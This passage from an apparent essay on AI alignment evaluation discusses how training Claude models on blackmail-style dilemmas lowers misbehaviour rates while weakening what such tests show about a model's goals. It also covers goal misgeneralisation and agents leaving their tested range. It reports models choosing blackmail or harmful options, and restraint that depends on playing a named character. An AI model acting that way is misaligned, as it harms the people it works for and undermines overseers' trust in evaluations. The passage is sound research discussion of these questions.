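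The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to the test, in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15 per cent. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1 per cent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

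Examples in which a *user* faced the dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice worked better. With about 3 million tokens of these, the model matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like cases and did better on an automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the model made harmful choices 19 per cent of the time.

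A near-zero score fits at least two descriptions: the model avoids harming people, or it avoids the harmful option in dilemmas like these. How well the score distinguishes between them depends on the model's training. Suppose a model with a general aversion to harm passes each dilemma 99 per cent of the time, and one without it passes 78 per cent of the time, as Sonnet 4 did at first. The first model has an 82 per cent chance of passing twenty in a row and the second has a 0.7 per cent chance, so twenty passes are strong evidence of the aversion. Now suppose that training on similar dilemmas raises the second model's pass rate to 99 per cent as well. Twenty passes are then equally likely from either model, so they don't help the auditor determine which one it is.

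Training a model on a test can make the claim about its behaviour truer while removing the test's support for the claim about its goal. Kutasov and colleagues report a case that fits this pattern. After training on dilemmas similar to the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in it, but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

The advice examples are better evidence of a general aversion, since the improvement appeared in situations unlike the training, but they still don't identify a single goal. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its restraint depended on playing a character it could stop playing. Kutasov and colleagues warn that Opus 4.5's score of 0 per cent on the current tests does not guarantee safety elsewhere.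 Anthropic likewise describes such evaluations as only proxies for real-world misalignment.

### Which ambiguities can be ignored

Much of this need not trouble someone who uses goals only to make predictions. For them, it makes no practical difference whether the real goal is a reward function or twice that function, and the same is true of any ambiguity that is tolerable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. The owner of a thermostat has no reason to care whether the thermostat's goal is warmth or following its rule, as long as both goals predict a comfortable house in every condition it will operate in.

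Others reply that safety depends on conditions nobody has tested. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that a goal can look right throughout training and turn out wrong in use, even when the developers specified the reward perfectly. Langosco and colleagues trace goal misgeneralisation to the kind of ambiguity that Amin and Singh removed by choosing new environments. An ambiguity can look harmless until the environment changes, as the reversed heater showed.

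Goals that fit a system's observed behaviour equally well may predict different behaviour in the situations where people will use it, so the differences between them matter even to someone who cares only about prediction. But no evidence could show that a system is safe in every conceivable situation under every conceivable goal, because for any record of good behaviour, some rule goal matches it exactly and then prescribes harm at the next step. A no-harm claim is useful only if it specifies the situations it covers and gives reasons for excluding such goals.

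The range is harder to specify for a capable agent than for a thermostat, because the agent's own actions partly determine which situations it encounters. The coin agent never encountered the area beyond the wall until the researchers let it through. An agent with internet access can leave its tested range on its own, and whether it does may depend on the goal that the tests failed to identify.
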